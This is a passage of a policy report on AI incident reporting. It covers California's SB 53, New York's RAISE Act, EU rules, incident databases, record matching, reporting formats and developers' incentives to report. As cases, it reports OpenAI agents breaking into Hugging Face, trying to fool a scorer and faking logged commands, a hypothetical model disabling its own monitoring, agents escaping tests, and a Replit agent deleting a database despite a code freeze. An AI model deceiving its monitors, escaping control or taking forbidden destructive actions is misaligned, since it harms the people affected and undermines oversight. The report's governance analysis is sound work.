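Snow was clearly right about three of the four forms. The agents injured nobody, and there is no sign that they caused damage close to $1 billion. The fourth form is much less certain. METR found that the agents were trying to fool an automated scorer and had faked some of the recorded commands, which looks much like deceiving a developer to get around its monitoring. The exception for tests designed to provoke such behaviour doesn't obviously apply, because OpenAI was testing the agents' hacking skills rather than their honesty.

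The remaining question is whether the deception demonstrated "materially increased catastrophic risk", which SB 53 gives no way to measure. One could argue that the phrase is meant to cover warning signs like about 700 agents attacking a company together, or that stealing information about a test is far less serious than a billion dollars in damage. METR published its findings 16 days after Snow spoke, so the Office may have reached its view without the evidence on faked commands.

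New York's law was not yet in force. If it had been, the same definition would have raised the same question for DIGIT to answer. The shorter deadline would not have mattered, because OpenAI published its announcement a day after it linked its agents to the break-in.

OpenAI notified the authorities in Europe, according to *Improving Frontier AI Incident Reporting Regimes*, a September brief from GovAI, a research organisation that studies AI governance. This doesn't prove that OpenAI was required to notify them. A cyberattack by a model fits the code's five-day category, but the intrusion didn't obviously cause any of the Act's four harms, unless the compromise of Hugging Face's systems counts as serious harm to property. The AI Act also mainly regulates models that companies have put on the European market, and most of the agents ran on an internal research model that OpenAI had not released,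 as Narayan (2026) points out in *New York Could Share Frontier AI Safety Reports Nationwide Without New Legislation*. SB 53 and the RAISE Act clearly cover internal use, and their forms include questions about it. Article 73 didn't apply, since an internal hacking test isn't a high-risk system on sale in Europe.

OpenAI therefore reported the incident to authorities in the European Union, though it is debatable whether the law there applied, while California, where the company is based, had no right to a report. California's Attorney General, Rob Bonta, opened an investigation anyway. An investigation can obtain far more information than a four-item form, but it begins only after an official has learned of the incident some other way.

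Beyond the July case, Mission Local reports that SB 53 failed to cover the German wiki episode and the intrusions that Anthropic and Meta disclosed. Rebecca Bauer-Kahan, who chairs the Assembly committee that held the hearing, said that no frontier company had met the law's thresholds when it passed and that it was "unclear to date if anyone is actually complying". If the Office of Emergency Services receives no reports, it can't easily tell whether nothing reportable has happened or companies aren't reporting.

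Both states had considered broader laws. Newsom vetoed an earlier California bill, SB 1047, in 2024. Its author, Senator Scott Wiener, believes it would have covered the Hugging Face incident. OpenAI's leaders opposed SB 1047 but have called for a stronger SB 53 since the summer. In New York, the version of the RAISE Act that the legislature passed in 2025 counted two further events as safety incidents if they gave evidence of a higher risk of critical harm: a model acting without a user's request, and a critical failure of the developer's controls. It defined critical harm as at least 100 deaths or serious injuries, or $1 billion in damage. The final law has a lower casualty threshold but a narrower list of warning signs.

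### Why a harm threshold misses warnings

A rule that requires a report only after harm has a clear trigger, because everyone can agree that a death has occurred, but the developer often sees the dangerous event and never sees the harm. Suppose a developer finds that its model has given a stranger detailed, accurate help with growing a pathogen. If the stranger uses that help, the harm will happen months later in a place the developer can't observe, and nobody may ever connect it to the model. SB 53 would not require the developer to report anything in the meantime.

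In *Stress-testing AI incident escalation*, Gomez, Harré and colleagues (2026) drew up eight criteria for deciding when an AI incident needs international attention and applied them to ten real incidents. They argue that a report should not wait for harm when there is little time to intervene, severe and irreversible harm is likely without action, and no single party can see both the danger and its result. They modeled this on the World Health Organization's list of diseases, such as smallpox, that a country must report from the first case. Their equivalent list for AI contains help with mass-casualty weapons, theft of model weights and loss of developer control.

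The OpenAI agents would have met the last of these in June. In California, the only trigger that works before anyone is hurt is the fourth one, on deception. (Gomez and colleagues quote SB 53's first trigger as including property damage, but that wording comes from the whistleblower rules and doesn't govern developers' reports.)

Harm that comes in small pieces can also stay below the threshold indefinitely. In one of the ten incidents, the chatbot Grok at its peak produced about 6,700 sexualised fake images an hour of people who had not consented. Each image might count as moderate harm, but California's definition requires 50 casualties or $1 billion in damage from a single incident. The EU's rules for banks instead require a bank to group technology failures that share a root cause and judge them together. They also use several moderate thresholds, such as 100,000 affected clients, 24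 hours of disruption or €100,000 in losses. A data breach that hurt 10,000 users could be a major incident at a bank but would be far below the California threshold.

The EU's definition of an AI incident has the opposite weakness. It is broad enough to include breaches of obligations that protect fundamental rights, but an engineer can't identify such a breach from a log. Someone would first have to list the obligations and decide what evidence would show a breach of each one.

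### Would a broader trigger flood the receiver?

The usual objection to a lower threshold is that it would bury the few reports that matter, and this worry has some basis. CISA's threat exchange distributed millions of indicators, and many recipients couldn't work out which ones to act on. NASA's staff, by one account, fully process only about a fifth of the reports they receive. DIGIT would be in a much worse position than either if every developer reported every unusual thing an agent did.

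Some harms are also so persistent that they would always meet a broad reporting trigger. OpenAI has estimated that about 0.07% of ChatGPT's weekly users, or roughly 500,000 people, show possible signs of psychosis or mania. Officials would learn nothing new from a rule that required a report on this every week. Gomez and colleagues suggest treating it the way banks treat fraud, where some loss is normal and staff alert others when the rate rises above an agreed limit. Before regulators could apply this approach to AI, companies would have to measure the same thing. OpenAI counts users with signs of a mental health emergency, while Anthropic counts conversations that could severely disempower the user.

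There is little sign of a flood of reports about escapes and intrusions, though. The TechRadar article counted roughly 30 incidents between July and October, which is fewer than two a week from four of the largest AI companies combined. Even its author's higher tally comes to about five a week. A legal duty to report would reveal incidents that the companies have kept to themselves, perhaps many, but an office with a handful of competent analysts could read several times the current number.

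The count also depends on what one report covers. Sidhu and colleagues describe whether a recurring failure counts as one incident or many as still an open problem, but no sensible rule would require a separate report for each of the 17,000 posts on the German wiki. The banks' method of grouping events by root cause would help both sides of this argument, because it produces fewer reports and makes it easier to spot small failures that add up.

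Ten chosen incidents can expose a gap in a rule, but they can't show how many trivial reports a wider rule would generate. Better evidence comes from Pennsylvania, where hospitals file more than 300,000 reports a year. Nearly all are minor, and the state copes by sending the minor ones only to an agency that studies them. A new AI office could probably manage a short list of events that developers must report regardless of harm. GovAI and others want mandatory reporting to include near misses. A duty to report every near miss would need either a much larger staff or a separate body like Pennsylvania's.

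### Many receivers and few lessons

Each legislature that requires reporting has created its own receiver, so reports do not go to a single national registry. Illinois will add another receiver from the start of 2027 under SB 315, which has similar requirements and also makes developers commission independent safety audits. *Toward a Federal Framework*, from the Washington think tank CSIS, lists further bills in Michigan and Massachusetts and describes a consensus forming around published safety frameworks, but that consensus doesn't settle where companies should send their reports.

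Suppose that at 9 a.m. on Monday 7 June 2027, a developer confirms that a model used inside the company has been disabling its own monitoring and hiding the fact, and decides that this meets the fourth definition. The developer must report to New York by 9 a.m. on Thursday and to California by 22 June. The AI Office may receive no report, because nobody has suffered any of the four European harms. Reporting to the two federal offices is voluntary. Both state forms require the same four items, so the second adds little paperwork, but no official is responsible for comparing this report with one that a rival filed elsewhere.

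The rival also learns nothing from any of these filings. California's Office of Emergency Services must send the Legislature and Governor an annual summary of the incidents it has reviewed, starting in January 2027. DIGIT must produce its own from January 2028, with observations on safety and any proposed changes to the law. Both must remove identifying details and leave out trade secrets and anything that would compromise security. Another developer would therefore probably first read about the June incident in January 2028, as part of a total. With so few frontier developers and perhaps one or two reports a year, a summary seems unlikely to be both anonymous and useful to an engineer.

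According to GovAI, EU rules also don't require an outside investigation of a serious incident or routine sharing of the lessons with other developers. In July, Anthropic was alerted by the public announcement rather than by OpenAI's notice to the EU authorities.

In January 2026, Center for Data Innovation's *New York's AI Safety Law Claims National Alignment but Delivers Fragmentation* (2026) predicted "more friction, not more coherence" from a second state law. New York's final amendment addressed part of that criticism by adopting California's definition, and the two states' incident reporting rules now differ mainly in their deadlines. Narayan argues that the states could share confidential reports through a platform that financial regulators already use, which would suit DIGIT's parent department and need no new law.

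Both laws also let developers follow a federal standard instead, if the state's office has designated a federal law, regulation or guidance document with reporting standards at least as strict as the state's. If a developer chooses this option, breaking the federal standard counts as breaking state law. The October federal practices probably don't qualify, because their reports to NIST and the NSA are voluntary, but a future federal rule could. A developer that used this option in New York would still have to send DIGIT a copy of every federal report at the same time. California doesn't require copies, so if Congress or the task force creates a national hub, the Office of Emergency Services could stop receiving reports from companies in its own state.

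## Joining records from different registries: definitions, formats and links between countries

From 2027, one serious AI incident could lead to reports in New York, Sacramento and Brussels, a notice in an industry exchange and dozens of news stories. Anyone who wants to learn from these records, or even count the incidents, must first work out which records describe the same event. Public databases of AI incidents have struggled with this for years.

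### Three public collections

The AI Incident Database (AIID), run by the non-profit Responsible AI Collaborative, depends on volunteers, who submit mostly news articles. Human editors decide whether each one describes a new incident. In *A Pragmatic Classification Framework for AI Incident Monitoring*, Mengesha, Owen and colleagues (2026) counted 1,460 incidents in the database. They found that 123 named contributors had sent 84% of its 5,866 submissions, and that most of these people submitted stories they happened to read. Their reading habits therefore heavily influence what gets into the database.

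The OECD's AI Incidents and Hazards Monitor (AIM) is largely automatic. It takes groups of related articles from a news-tracking service, and language models label each group as an incident, a hazard (an event that could plausibly have led to an incident) or neither. Mengesha and colleagues counted 9,218 incidents and 5,312 hazards in AIM.

AIAAIC (AI, Algorithmic and Automation Incidents and Controversies) accepts cases from anyone and reviews them before publication, according to *Advancing Trustworthy AI for Sustainable Development* (2025). Because it includes controversies, a dispute over a company's training data can qualify even if no system malfunctioned. Its definition of an incident, which Sidhu and colleagues quote, covers only an event "that becomes public", so a confidential report wouldn't count.

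The collections also classify events differently. AIM's software labels each event with a type of harm, a severity and the groups affected. AIID offers several classification schemes, on the theory that reasonable people may classify the same incident differently. But Sidhu and colleagues found that nobody had applied any of these schemes to the whole database.

Even a field that two collections share can mislead if they define it differently, and the mismatch is harder to notice than a missing field. AIID lists both Meta and the hackers who exploited one of its AI systems as "deployers" of that system. Under the EU's AI Act, a deployer is whoever uses a system under their own authority, which would leave the hackers out. *Whose Risks Count?* therefore ignored the databases' labels and identified the deployers again from the original articles.

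### Why one event appears several times or not at all

AIM processes news in a rolling four-day window, so it may treat articles published further apart as separate events. Five days passed between Hugging Face's disclosure of its break-in and OpenAI's disclosure, so AIM could record the case as two events. A lawsuit or court ruling can lead to another entry months later.

AIID's entries can have the opposite problem. Mengesha and colleagues searched the database for conversations in which a chatbot encouraged self-harm or failed to discourage it. They found 12 entries for 2025, which together represented between 10,014 and 110,025 cases. One entry might describe a single death, while another reported an OpenAI statement about its users as a whole.

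Combining collections increases the number of duplicate records. The website ai-incidents.eu, which the Düsseldorf company City Update launched in 2026, offers 25,824 records from seven collections, including AIM, AIID and a list of court cases involving material that AI had invented. The Austrian newspaper Heute points out that several records may describe the same event. The total therefore doesn't show how many incidents occurred. Each record links to its original source and shows whether the information came from a provider, an affected person or an independent investigation, which helps readers check individual cases.

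Many other events never appear. Mengesha and colleagues describe six conditions that an event must meet to enter a database:

1. someone can detect the harm;
2. someone recognises that AI contributed to it;
3. someone makes a record, and the record survives;
4. the record reaches a person who reports it;
5. the database picks up the report;
6. the event fits the database's definition.

The false tip to the Philadelphia police did not meet the second condition until Anthropic discovered that Claude had sent it. A credit-scoring model that penalises certain postcodes in a non-English-speaking country might never meet that condition. Its victims may all lack the money to sue, and the lender may replace the model before anyone notices the pattern.

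### Deciding whether two records match

The *Whose Risks Count?* researchers combined all three public collections. Their method had four main steps:

1. They joined records that cited the same article or the same AIID number.
2. They removed AIM events in which no harm had occurred or AI had played no part.
3. They grouped records with dates up to 45 days apart and similar words in their titles and summaries.
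4. A language model divided each group into separate incidents, and further runs checked the closest pairs.

This left 9,001 incidents, of which 6,129 came from AIM alone.

The researchers told the model to keep records apart when it was unsure, because a missed match only leaves a duplicate, while a wrong match merges two incidents into one. This is sensible for a catalogue, but it distorts any estimate that uses the matches to work out how many incidents are missing.

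Dates are a weak basis for matching records. Where the researchers knew when the harm began, the date in the database was typically 117 days later. If one registry dates a case from the start of the harm and another from the first news story, their dates may be months apart. In public collections, a shared news article can still link the two records, but confidential reports to regulators may not cite any articles.

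People can check more matches by hand when a collection is small. Kumar, HN and colleagues (2026), in *The Agent Incident Registry*, gathered 602 candidate records of failures and security flaws involving AI agents. A curator reviewed every proposed match, which reduced the total to 487. The team also had to decide what counts as a separate record. For example, a software flaw and a later attack that exploits it get separate records only if the attack has its own source and raises a separate question about actual harm.

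Frontier developers could prevent most of this guesswork by giving each incident a number when they first report it and repeating that number in every later report, whoever receives it. New York, California and the federal offices could then recognise the same event without comparing descriptions. Security teams have used shared numbers, known as CVE identifiers, for software flaws since 1999. An incident number wouldn't connect a developer's report with a victim's until one of the two parties knew about the other's report.

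### The OECD and CSET formats

The OECD paper *Towards a common reporting framework for AI incidents* (Perset, Aranda and Rispal, 2025) sets out a common form for countries and registries to adopt. The form's 29 questions were chosen from 88 candidates drawn from four existing schemes, including AIM and AIID. Ten of the 29 appeared in at least three of the schemes, and the other 19 fill gaps. Some answers are free text, while others use fixed choices that are easier to compare, such as a severity scale from "hazard" to "disaster".

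Only seven questions are compulsory:

- a title;
- a description;
- how the AI system relates to the incident;
- who is submitting the report;
- supporting material;
- severity;
- the type of harm.

The OECD's form makes the date, the country, the AI system's name and the company behind it optional. This is understandable because anyone may use the form, and a victim may not know which model was involved. But these facts are the most useful for telling whether two reports describe the same event. The OECD lets each authority make more questions compulsory, and an authority that plans to exchange records should make these four compulsory first.

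CSET, a Georgetown University centre, has proposed components for compulsory reports that voluntary and citizen reports could also use. They include the type of incident, the nature and severity of the harm, technical data, the people and organisations affected, and the circumstances. CSET calls the list intentionally high-level, so a regulator would still have to turn "technical data" into specific questions. CSET also recommends an independent agency to investigate incidents, because some facts are not apparent when someone files a report.

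Neither proposal covers agent failures in enough detail. The OECD form has questions about a system's task, its highest level of autonomy and any interaction between AI systems, but none about the tools an agent could use, the permissions it had or what it did at each step. A company could attach its logs as supporting material, but other registries couldn't easily search or compare them.

Ezell, Roberts-Gaal and Chan (2025), in *Incident Analysis for AI Agents*, identify three kinds of information that investigators need:

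- activity logs, including the agent's written reasoning where it exists;
- system documentation and access, which can reveal problems in the training, the standing instructions or the surrounding software;
- details of the tools the agent used and any faults in them.

One example is a customer-support agent that looks up each customer's past orders. If the agent reaches the ordering system's request limit, it can't see those orders and gives generic advice instead. Another company that read a report describing only the poor advice might retrain its model, but with the tool log it would see that it should raise the limit.

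A first report needn't contain all of this, but an exchange format could include a short list of the logs, who holds them and when the holder will delete them. This would help an investigator without sending private conversations to every registry.

### One record in two formats

In July 2025 a coding agent on the software platform Replit reportedly deleted a database that a business was using. It did this during a code freeze, when nobody was supposed to change the software, and despite repeated instructions to change nothing. Kumar and colleagues list the case as AIR-2025-0061.

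The table shows roughly what would happen if their registry sent the record to one that uses the OECD form.

| Agent Incident Registry | OECD form | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Identifier: AIR-2025-0061 | No matching question | Lost, unless the sender adds it as a note |
| Vendor and system: Replit's coding agent | System name and organisation, both optional | Kept |
| Outcome: actual loss of data | Severity "incident"; harm type "economic/property" | Kept |
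| Causal role: the agent acted | Relation to the incident: "direct cause" | Kept |
| Level of autonomy | Highest autonomy level, on a different scale | Approximate |
| Failure without an attacker | A tick box for unintended or wrongful use | Unclear |
| Capability: changing a live database | No matching question | Lost as a searchable field |
| Safeguard: a freeze and repeated instructions, which failed | No matching question | Lost as a searchable field |

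An empty tick box on the OECD form could mean either that nobody misused the system or that the reporter didn't know. Kumar and colleagues mark unknown facts explicitly, so transferring their records to the OECD form would lose that distinction.

The missing details might remain in the written description, but an analyst couldn't reliably search the OECD records for agents that had ignored an instruction to stop. Translating a record from the OECD format would lose the answers to its questions about the affected industry, effects on human rights and the submitter's connection to the case. A registry that translates records should therefore keep the originals too. Even the originals may not be enough in this case, because neither format requires submitters to include the commands the agent ran.

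### Estimating how many incidents are missing

If two registries can match their records, they can estimate how many events neither of them recorded. Biologists developed the method, called capture-recapture, by marking animals, releasing them and counting how many of them turned up in a second catch. Epidemiologists use it to estimate how many cases are missing from disease registries.

Suppose registry A has 120 incidents, registry B has 80, and 40 appear in both. A has recorded half of B's incidents. If A is equally likely to record the incidents that B missed, then A's 120 records are about half of all incidents, and the estimated total is:

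120 × 80 / 40 = 240

Together the registries hold 160 different incidents (120 + 80 − 40), so about 80 appear in neither.

The calculation assumes that the two registries are independent, meaning that an incident's presence in one doesn't change its chance of being in the other. They must also cover the same kinds of event, places and dates.

AIID and AIM don't meet the first condition. Mengesha and colleagues think the two draw on largely overlapping sources, and both depend mainly on the press. Suppose there were 1,000 incidents but journalists covered only 240. If A recorded half of the covered incidents and B independently recorded a third, they would again have 120 and 80 records, with 40 in common. The estimate would still be 240, and it would miss the 760 incidents that journalists didn't cover.

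Dependence between the registries can also make the estimate too high. If developers thought that reporting to one registry excused them from reporting to another, the two would share few incidents even if together they had recorded nearly all of them. But if the same conscientious companies reported to both and the others reported to neither, the overlap would be large and the estimate too low.

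Errors in matching can matter just as much. This table uses the same 120 and 80 records but changes the number of matches found.

| Matches found | Estimated total | Estimated to be in neither registry |
|---|---|---|
| 50, including 10 false matches | 192 | 42 |
| 40, all correct | 240 | 80 |
| 30, with 10 missed | 320 | 150 |
| 20, with 20 missed | 480 | 300 |

Missing a quarter of the true matches between registries raises the estimated total number of incidents by a third and nearly doubles the estimated number of unrecorded ones. The rule in *Whose Risks Count?* of keeping doubtful matches as separate records would also raise these estimates.

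Matching errors distort the estimate more when the numbers are small. If two registries for frontier developers held six and four incidents, with two in common, the estimated total would be 12. One missed match would double it to 24, and one false match would cut it to eight. For incidents this rare, inspecting random transcripts would be a better check.

Comparing more than two sources can help estimate how many incidents all of them missed. *Probabilistic Estimation of Hidden Migrant Fatalities Along the Central Mediterranean Route* (2026) does this for deadly incidents, using the pattern of which reporting systems recorded each one. It also accounts for the number of deaths in each incident, since an unrecorded incident could involve one death or many.

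Self-driving cars offer AI researchers a more promising pair of sources for estimating the total number of incidents than two news databases do. *AI Incident Monitoring through a Public Health Lens* compares 75 self-driving car incidents in AIID with the collision reports that California requires from companies testing these cars. To estimate a total, researchers would have to limit both sets to the same cars and places. Even then, the sources wouldn't be fully independent, because journalists can read the state's reports. Kumar and colleagues make no such estimate from their own 115 duplicates, because their sources overlap and they didn't sample them at random.

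### How Sentinel asks questions without collecting the records

A registry's operator can answer some questions without collecting the records. In 2007 Congress told the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) to build a system for monitoring the safety of drugs already on the market. The FDA built Sentinel, which uses the records of health insurers and care providers but leaves those records with the organisations that hold them.

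A Sentinel study works roughly like this:

1. Each organisation arranges a copy of its data in the same tables, with the same codes for prescriptions, diagnoses and other events, and keeps that copy on its own computers.
2. The FDA chooses a question, and a coordinating centre turns it into a program.
3. Each organisation runs the program on its own data and checks the output.
4. The organisations return results, usually counts without patients' names, and the centre combines them.

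The FDA used an early version of Sentinel to study dabigatran, a new blood thinner, after many reports of serious bleeding. The reports alone couldn't show whether it was more dangerous than warfarin, the older drug, because doctors may report problems with a new drug more readily. In 2012 the agency compared bleeding among new users of each drug and announced that the rate for dabigatran did not appear to be higher. This quick comparison was useful but not conclusive. In 2014 a larger study of Medicare patients found that dabigatran users had less bleeding in the brain but more in the gut.

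For AI, a neutral body could ask each developer to count the test runs in which an agent contacted an address outside its permitted list. Suppose one company finds three such runs in 150,000 and another finds 12 in 200,000, which are rates of two and six per 100,000. The second company might have riskier agents, or it might log failed connections that the first ignores. Developers would therefore have to agree on common tables and definitions before the first query, as Sentinel's partners did.

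Totals also can't show whether two organisations are describing the same event. To check, they could compare coded identifiers. If Hugging Face and OpenAI had used the same secret key to turn server names into codes, an intermediary could have matched the server in Hugging Face's evidence to OpenAI without learning the server's name. The method would fail if the companies wrote the name differently. It would also have required OpenAI to submit codes for its servers before it knew it was involved.

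### Shared formats for evaluation results

Test scores for AI models can look comparable when they aren't. In 2023 Hugging Face examined three programs for running MMLU, a widely used multiple-choice exam. The same model, Meta's LLaMA 65B, scored about 64% with two of them and 49% with the third. The programs used the same questions but differed in how they presented them and how they determined which answer the model had chosen.

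Agent tests have more settings that can change a score. Ezell and colleagues note that agents can do better with repeated attempts or more computing power for reasoning. A useful record would include the exact versions of the model and the test, the instructions, the tools, the number of attempts, the computing budget, the scoring method and any safeguards switched off. Without these details, readers couldn't tell whether a company's low score for cyberattacks came from a safe model or a weak test.

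Part of a shared format already exists. The UK's AI Security Institute publishes Inspect, free evaluation software that saves each run in a standard log with the task, model, settings, messages and scores. Two organisations that use Inspect can read each other's logs with the same tools. They still have to agree on what counts as success, and they may be unwilling to share logs that contain dangerous answers or secret test questions.

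Common categories would also let developers check whether their tests cover real failures. Kumar and colleagues checked InjecAgent, a set of 1,054 test cases for agents, against the registry. The cases involved only three of the registry's 12 attack surfaces (the parts of a system where trouble can enter), and every case involved an attacker. The registry also includes 92 failures that no attacker triggered, so an agent could get a perfect score on InjecAgent and still delete a customer's database on its own.

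### Links between countries

An AI agent in one country can break into a system in another within minutes, so governments have started to discuss how to warn each other. On 25 September 2026, after a summit in Washington, the United States and China agreed to set up a channel for AI incidents. *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) quotes both governments' statements, which closely match, except that the American one uses the term "super intelligence".

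The proposed US-China channel resembles a crisis hotline more than a registry. According to Tom's Hardware's *US and China propose hotline to de-escalate AI threats*, negotiators wanted it to carry warnings about rogue AI systems and about actions the other side might mistake for an attack. A short, fast message may be enough to prevent a military response, but to stop a rogue system, the receiving country would also need details it could look for in its own logs, such as server addresses and times.

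EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026) reported on 17 November that public statements did not specify who would staff the channel or what would follow an alert. It is also unclear whether either government would have anything to send. In a commentary in the Slovenian newspaper Delo, Lizzi C. Lee and Simon Hedlin argue that leading companies in both countries don't give their governments the necessary information. China's government has more power over its companies than the American government does, but several agencies share responsibility for AI. Many of the best technical experts also work at private institutes that can't demand access to models or logs.

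At a virtual meeting on 28 October that involved the European Commission and 22 countries, Singapore's prime minister, Lawrence Wong, proposed an international pilot for reporting AI incidents. According to AsiaOne's *PM Wong proposes international AI incident-reporting pilot to strengthen frontier AI safety* (2026), interested countries would first agree on common incident categories and the information to share. They would then explore secure ways to collect and exchange that information, and consider a wider system only after seeing what worked.

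Wong wants the pilot to learn from near misses that existing laws don't cover, and from the businesses and governments that use AI as well as its developers. Before anyone builds a database, a small group could test whether officials in different countries classify the same ten cases the same way. The OECD form, with added questions about agents, would be an obvious starting point.

Global News reports that governments including Canada, Japan, Norway, the Netherlands and Bahrain endorsed a French-led statement in November 2026, along with Anthropic, OpenAI, Microsoft and the Canadian developer Cohere. They committed to "early warning systems" for "serious cyber and AI control incidents". They also plan a public repository of non-sensitive information about AI risk assessments, in a standard format that would let readers compare models.

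The statement is not binding. Florian Martin-Bariteau, a law professor at the University of Ottawa, told Global News that he had no objection to its contents but expected it to fail without regulators to follow it up. Even with enforcement, companies will want to keep sensitive details of how they tested their models out of the repository, but readers will need some of those details to know whether two assessments are comparable. The signatories could require companies to report the number of attempts, the computing budget and the state of the safeguards without publishing any dangerous prompts or answers.

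## Why a developer reports or stays silent under each design

A common reporting format is useful only if companies use it. In other industries, the share of companies that report incidents varies widely, and legal requirements explain little of the variation.

| Scheme | Duty to report | Participation | Likely reasons |
|---|---|---|---|
| NASA's aviation system | None | Usually more than 10,000 reports a month | Waiver of some penalties; names destroyed |
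| NASA's railway system | None | 23 of about 800 companies | Companies saw little benefit |
| Bird strikes on commercial aircraft | Mostly none | An estimated 91% of strikes | Obvious event, little blame |
| Hospitals reporting to PSOs | None | 59% of hospitals | Privilege and useful advice, but more paperwork |
| PSOs reporting to the national network | None | 3 of 44 PSOs | Costly conversion, general statistics in return |
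| Federal cyber exchange | None | 304 participants in 2020, 105 in 2024 | Legal protection, but data of limited use |
| Serious hospital harm, 2018 sample | State or federal rules | 5 of 15 events | Confusion about the criteria |
| Pennsylvania's hospitals | State law | All 215 hospitals | One system; near misses go to a body that only studies them |

Wei and Heim write that few railway companies joined NASA's scheme, and that some of those later left because they thought it ineffective. Wei and Heim also note that the FAA involved the aviation industry early in designing its own scheme. *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (2025) suggests that reporting works best when reporters want to reduce the risk, or when they get a safe harbour or some other reward.

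### A developer's costs and benefits

A simple model helps to explain these differences. Let G be what a firm gains from reporting: useful lessons in return, credit for honesty and any legal protection. Let C be the expected cost in lawsuits, regulation, lost reputation and help to rivals. The firm reports voluntarily if

G > C

Under a mandate, silence also carries a risk. If p is the chance that the authorities detect it and F is the penalty, the firm reports if

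G + p × F > C

C includes only the extra cost of reporting. If a victim can sue anyway, the lawsuit itself doesn't count, but any admissions in the report that strengthen the victim's case do.

Suppose an AI agent deletes another company's records, and the victim notices and keeps its logs. In another case, an agent escapes from a test and spends an hour on the open internet but damages nothing. Only the developer's records show the escape. The amounts below are invented.

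| | Visible harm | Hidden near miss |
|---|---|---|
| Lessons and credit | $300,000 | $100,000 |
| Legal protection | None | None |
| Lawsuits and regulation | −$500,000 | −$400,000 |
| Lost reputation | −$200,000 | −$120,000 |
| Help to rivals | −$100,000 | −$80,000 |
| **Result of reporting voluntarily** | **−$500,000** | **−$500,000** |
| Chance that the authorities detect silence | 90% | 2% |
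| Expected fine avoided, if the fine is $1 million | $900,000 | $20,000 |
| **Result of reporting under a mandate** | **+$400,000** | **−$480,000** |

Without a mandate, the developer reports neither the harm nor the near miss. Under a mandate, it reports the harm because the victim would probably complain and reveal that the developer hadn't reported it. It still doesn't report the near miss, because it will almost certainly never be fined for staying silent.

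At a 2% chance of detection, the fine would have to exceed $25 million to make the developer report the near miss. New York's highest fine, $3 million for a repeat violation, would add only $60,000 to the expected cost of silence. The EU's maximum of 3% of turnover would exceed that $25 million for any company with a turnover above about $830 million, but the EU's reporting duty doesn't cover near misses. A regulator would also be unlikely to impose the maximum for an escape that hurt nobody.

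Better detection would give the developer a stronger reason to report. If outside reviewers sampled developers' transcripts and raised the chance of detection to 20%, a $3 million fine would add $600,000 to the expected cost of staying silent, and the developer would report.

Mandates are therefore weakest for near misses, which offer most of the lessons. Wei and Heim cite one estimate that near misses are up to 300 times as common as harmful events.

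A mandate can also change the other amounts in the table. A company gets less credit for a report it had to make, but it may suffer less embarrassment if its rivals have to report too. The mandate may also reduce what the company itself knows. Wei and Heim cite research suggesting that fear of reprisal affects reporting inside an organisation when the law requires the organisation to pass on reports that identify people.

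The model fits some of the events of 2026 better than others. OpenAI kept quiet about its agents' posts on the German wiki until outsiders published them, as the model predicts. But Anthropic disclosed intrusions that the victims hadn't noticed. It may have cared about more than its own interests, or OpenAI's announcement nine days earlier may have made a similar admission less damaging and silence riskier.

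### Free riding

A company can also take lessons from an exchange and contribute nothing. Gordon, Loeb and Lucyshyn (2003), in *Sharing Information on Computer Systems Security*, modelled this problem for two firms. Each firm decides how much to spend on security and how much of the resulting knowledge to share. The first firm tries to minimise

P(x₁, θ₂x₂) × L + x₁

Here x₁ is the firm's own spending, x₂ is the other firm's spending, θ₂ is the share of its knowledge that the other firm passes on, P is the probability of a breach, and L is the loss from one.

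In the simplest version, a dollar's worth of the other firm's knowledge is as useful to a firm as a dollar of its own spending. Suppose each firm would spend $10 million working alone. If an enforced agreement makes both share half of what they learn, each will spend about $6.7 million, a third less, and be as safe as before because it receives knowledge worth another $3.3 million.

If the first firm stops sharing but still receives the other's knowledge, the second firm has to spend $10 million again. Half of that spending still benefits the first firm, which needs to spend only $5 million itself. The second firm gets nothing in return for sharing, so it has no reason to continue. Gordon and colleagues conclude that without further incentives neither firm will share anything.

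In the model, firms withhold information even though sharing it is free and brings no lawsuits or embarrassment. A firm withholds because sharing would let the other firm spend less on security, leaving less to learn from it. The limited evidence available at the time also suggested that firms shared little. In a 2002 survey that Gordon and colleagues cite, about 48% of respondents said their company notified nobody after a security incident, and fewer than 10% said it notified an industry sharing centre (ISAC).

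In this model, compulsory sharing would lower both firms' costs, but each would still spend too little on security because it would ignore the benefit to the other firm. In one of the paper's examples, a firm cuts its spending so much that a breach becomes slightly more likely. An AI developer that expected warnings from its rivals might likewise search its own transcripts less often.

An exchange can give firms a reason to share by excluding those that don't. The first firm would then spend $6.7 million as a member or $10 million alone, so it would share.

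But the rule assumes that the exchange can tell how much each developer is holding back, and an exchange for AI incidents usually couldn't. A developer might keep its access by reporting a few minor jailbreaks while saying nothing about an escaped agent. A quota would encourage developers to send more reports, but not necessarily the important ones.

Excluding companies is also a safety risk, because a start-up with no incidents to report may need the warnings most. An exchange could send urgent warnings to everyone and reserve detailed analyses, tests and private meetings for contributors. Gordon and colleagues suggest a more elaborate solution, in which each member pays for the others' actual losses and receives a fixed subsidy. This would give members a reason to protect one another, but the exchange would have to know how much each member could lose and how well that member's security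 worked.

Gal-Or and Ghose (2005), in *The Economic Incentives for Sharing Security Information*, reached a more hopeful result by adding customers to the model. Two rivals choose how much to invest in security and how much information to share, then set their prices. Sharing can hurt a firm because news of a breach may leak and drive customers away. In 2003, for example, the security company NGSS cut ties with CERT, a government-sponsored reporting centre, after accusing it of passing information about software flaws to third parties.

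Sharing can also increase demand, because customers trust a firm more if they know it is learning from a competitor. When sharing has this effect, more sharing by one firm encourages more by the other. Larger firms share more, as do firms whose products are close substitutes. A less admirable reason to share is that a rival that customers trust more can charge higher prices, which makes it easier for both firms to avoid a price war. Even when sharing increases demand, firms share less than would be best for society. If one firm's sharing reduces demand for the other's product, neither shares.

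Wei and Heim, by contrast, think competition may discourage AI developers from sharing. Whether it does depends largely on how customers react to news that, for example, one developer's agents have escaped. They may feel reassured that its rivals can learn from the case, or they may trust every developer less. Neither economic paper tested its model on real sharing decisions.

### What listed companies told investors

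American securities law already requires listed companies to disclose some bad news. Much of this duty depends on whether the news is material, meaning that a reasonable investor would be substantially likely to consider it important. The company itself makes the first judgement about whether the news is material.

Chincholikar and Chawla (2026), in *The AI incident disclosure shadow*, checked how often AI incidents appeared in companies' official filings. They took 1,389 incidents dated between 2019 and 2026 from the AI Incident Database and matched 307 to 21 American listed companies. Alphabet accounted for 86 and Meta for 81. For each matched incident, they searched the company's annual, quarterly and current reports from the following 12 months.

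| Strongest disclosure they found | Incidents | Share |
|---|---|---|
| The incident itself | 4 | 1.3% |
| Only a related lawsuit, investigation or other legal consequence | 3 | 1.0% |
| Only general language about that kind of technology or harm | 278 | 90.6% |
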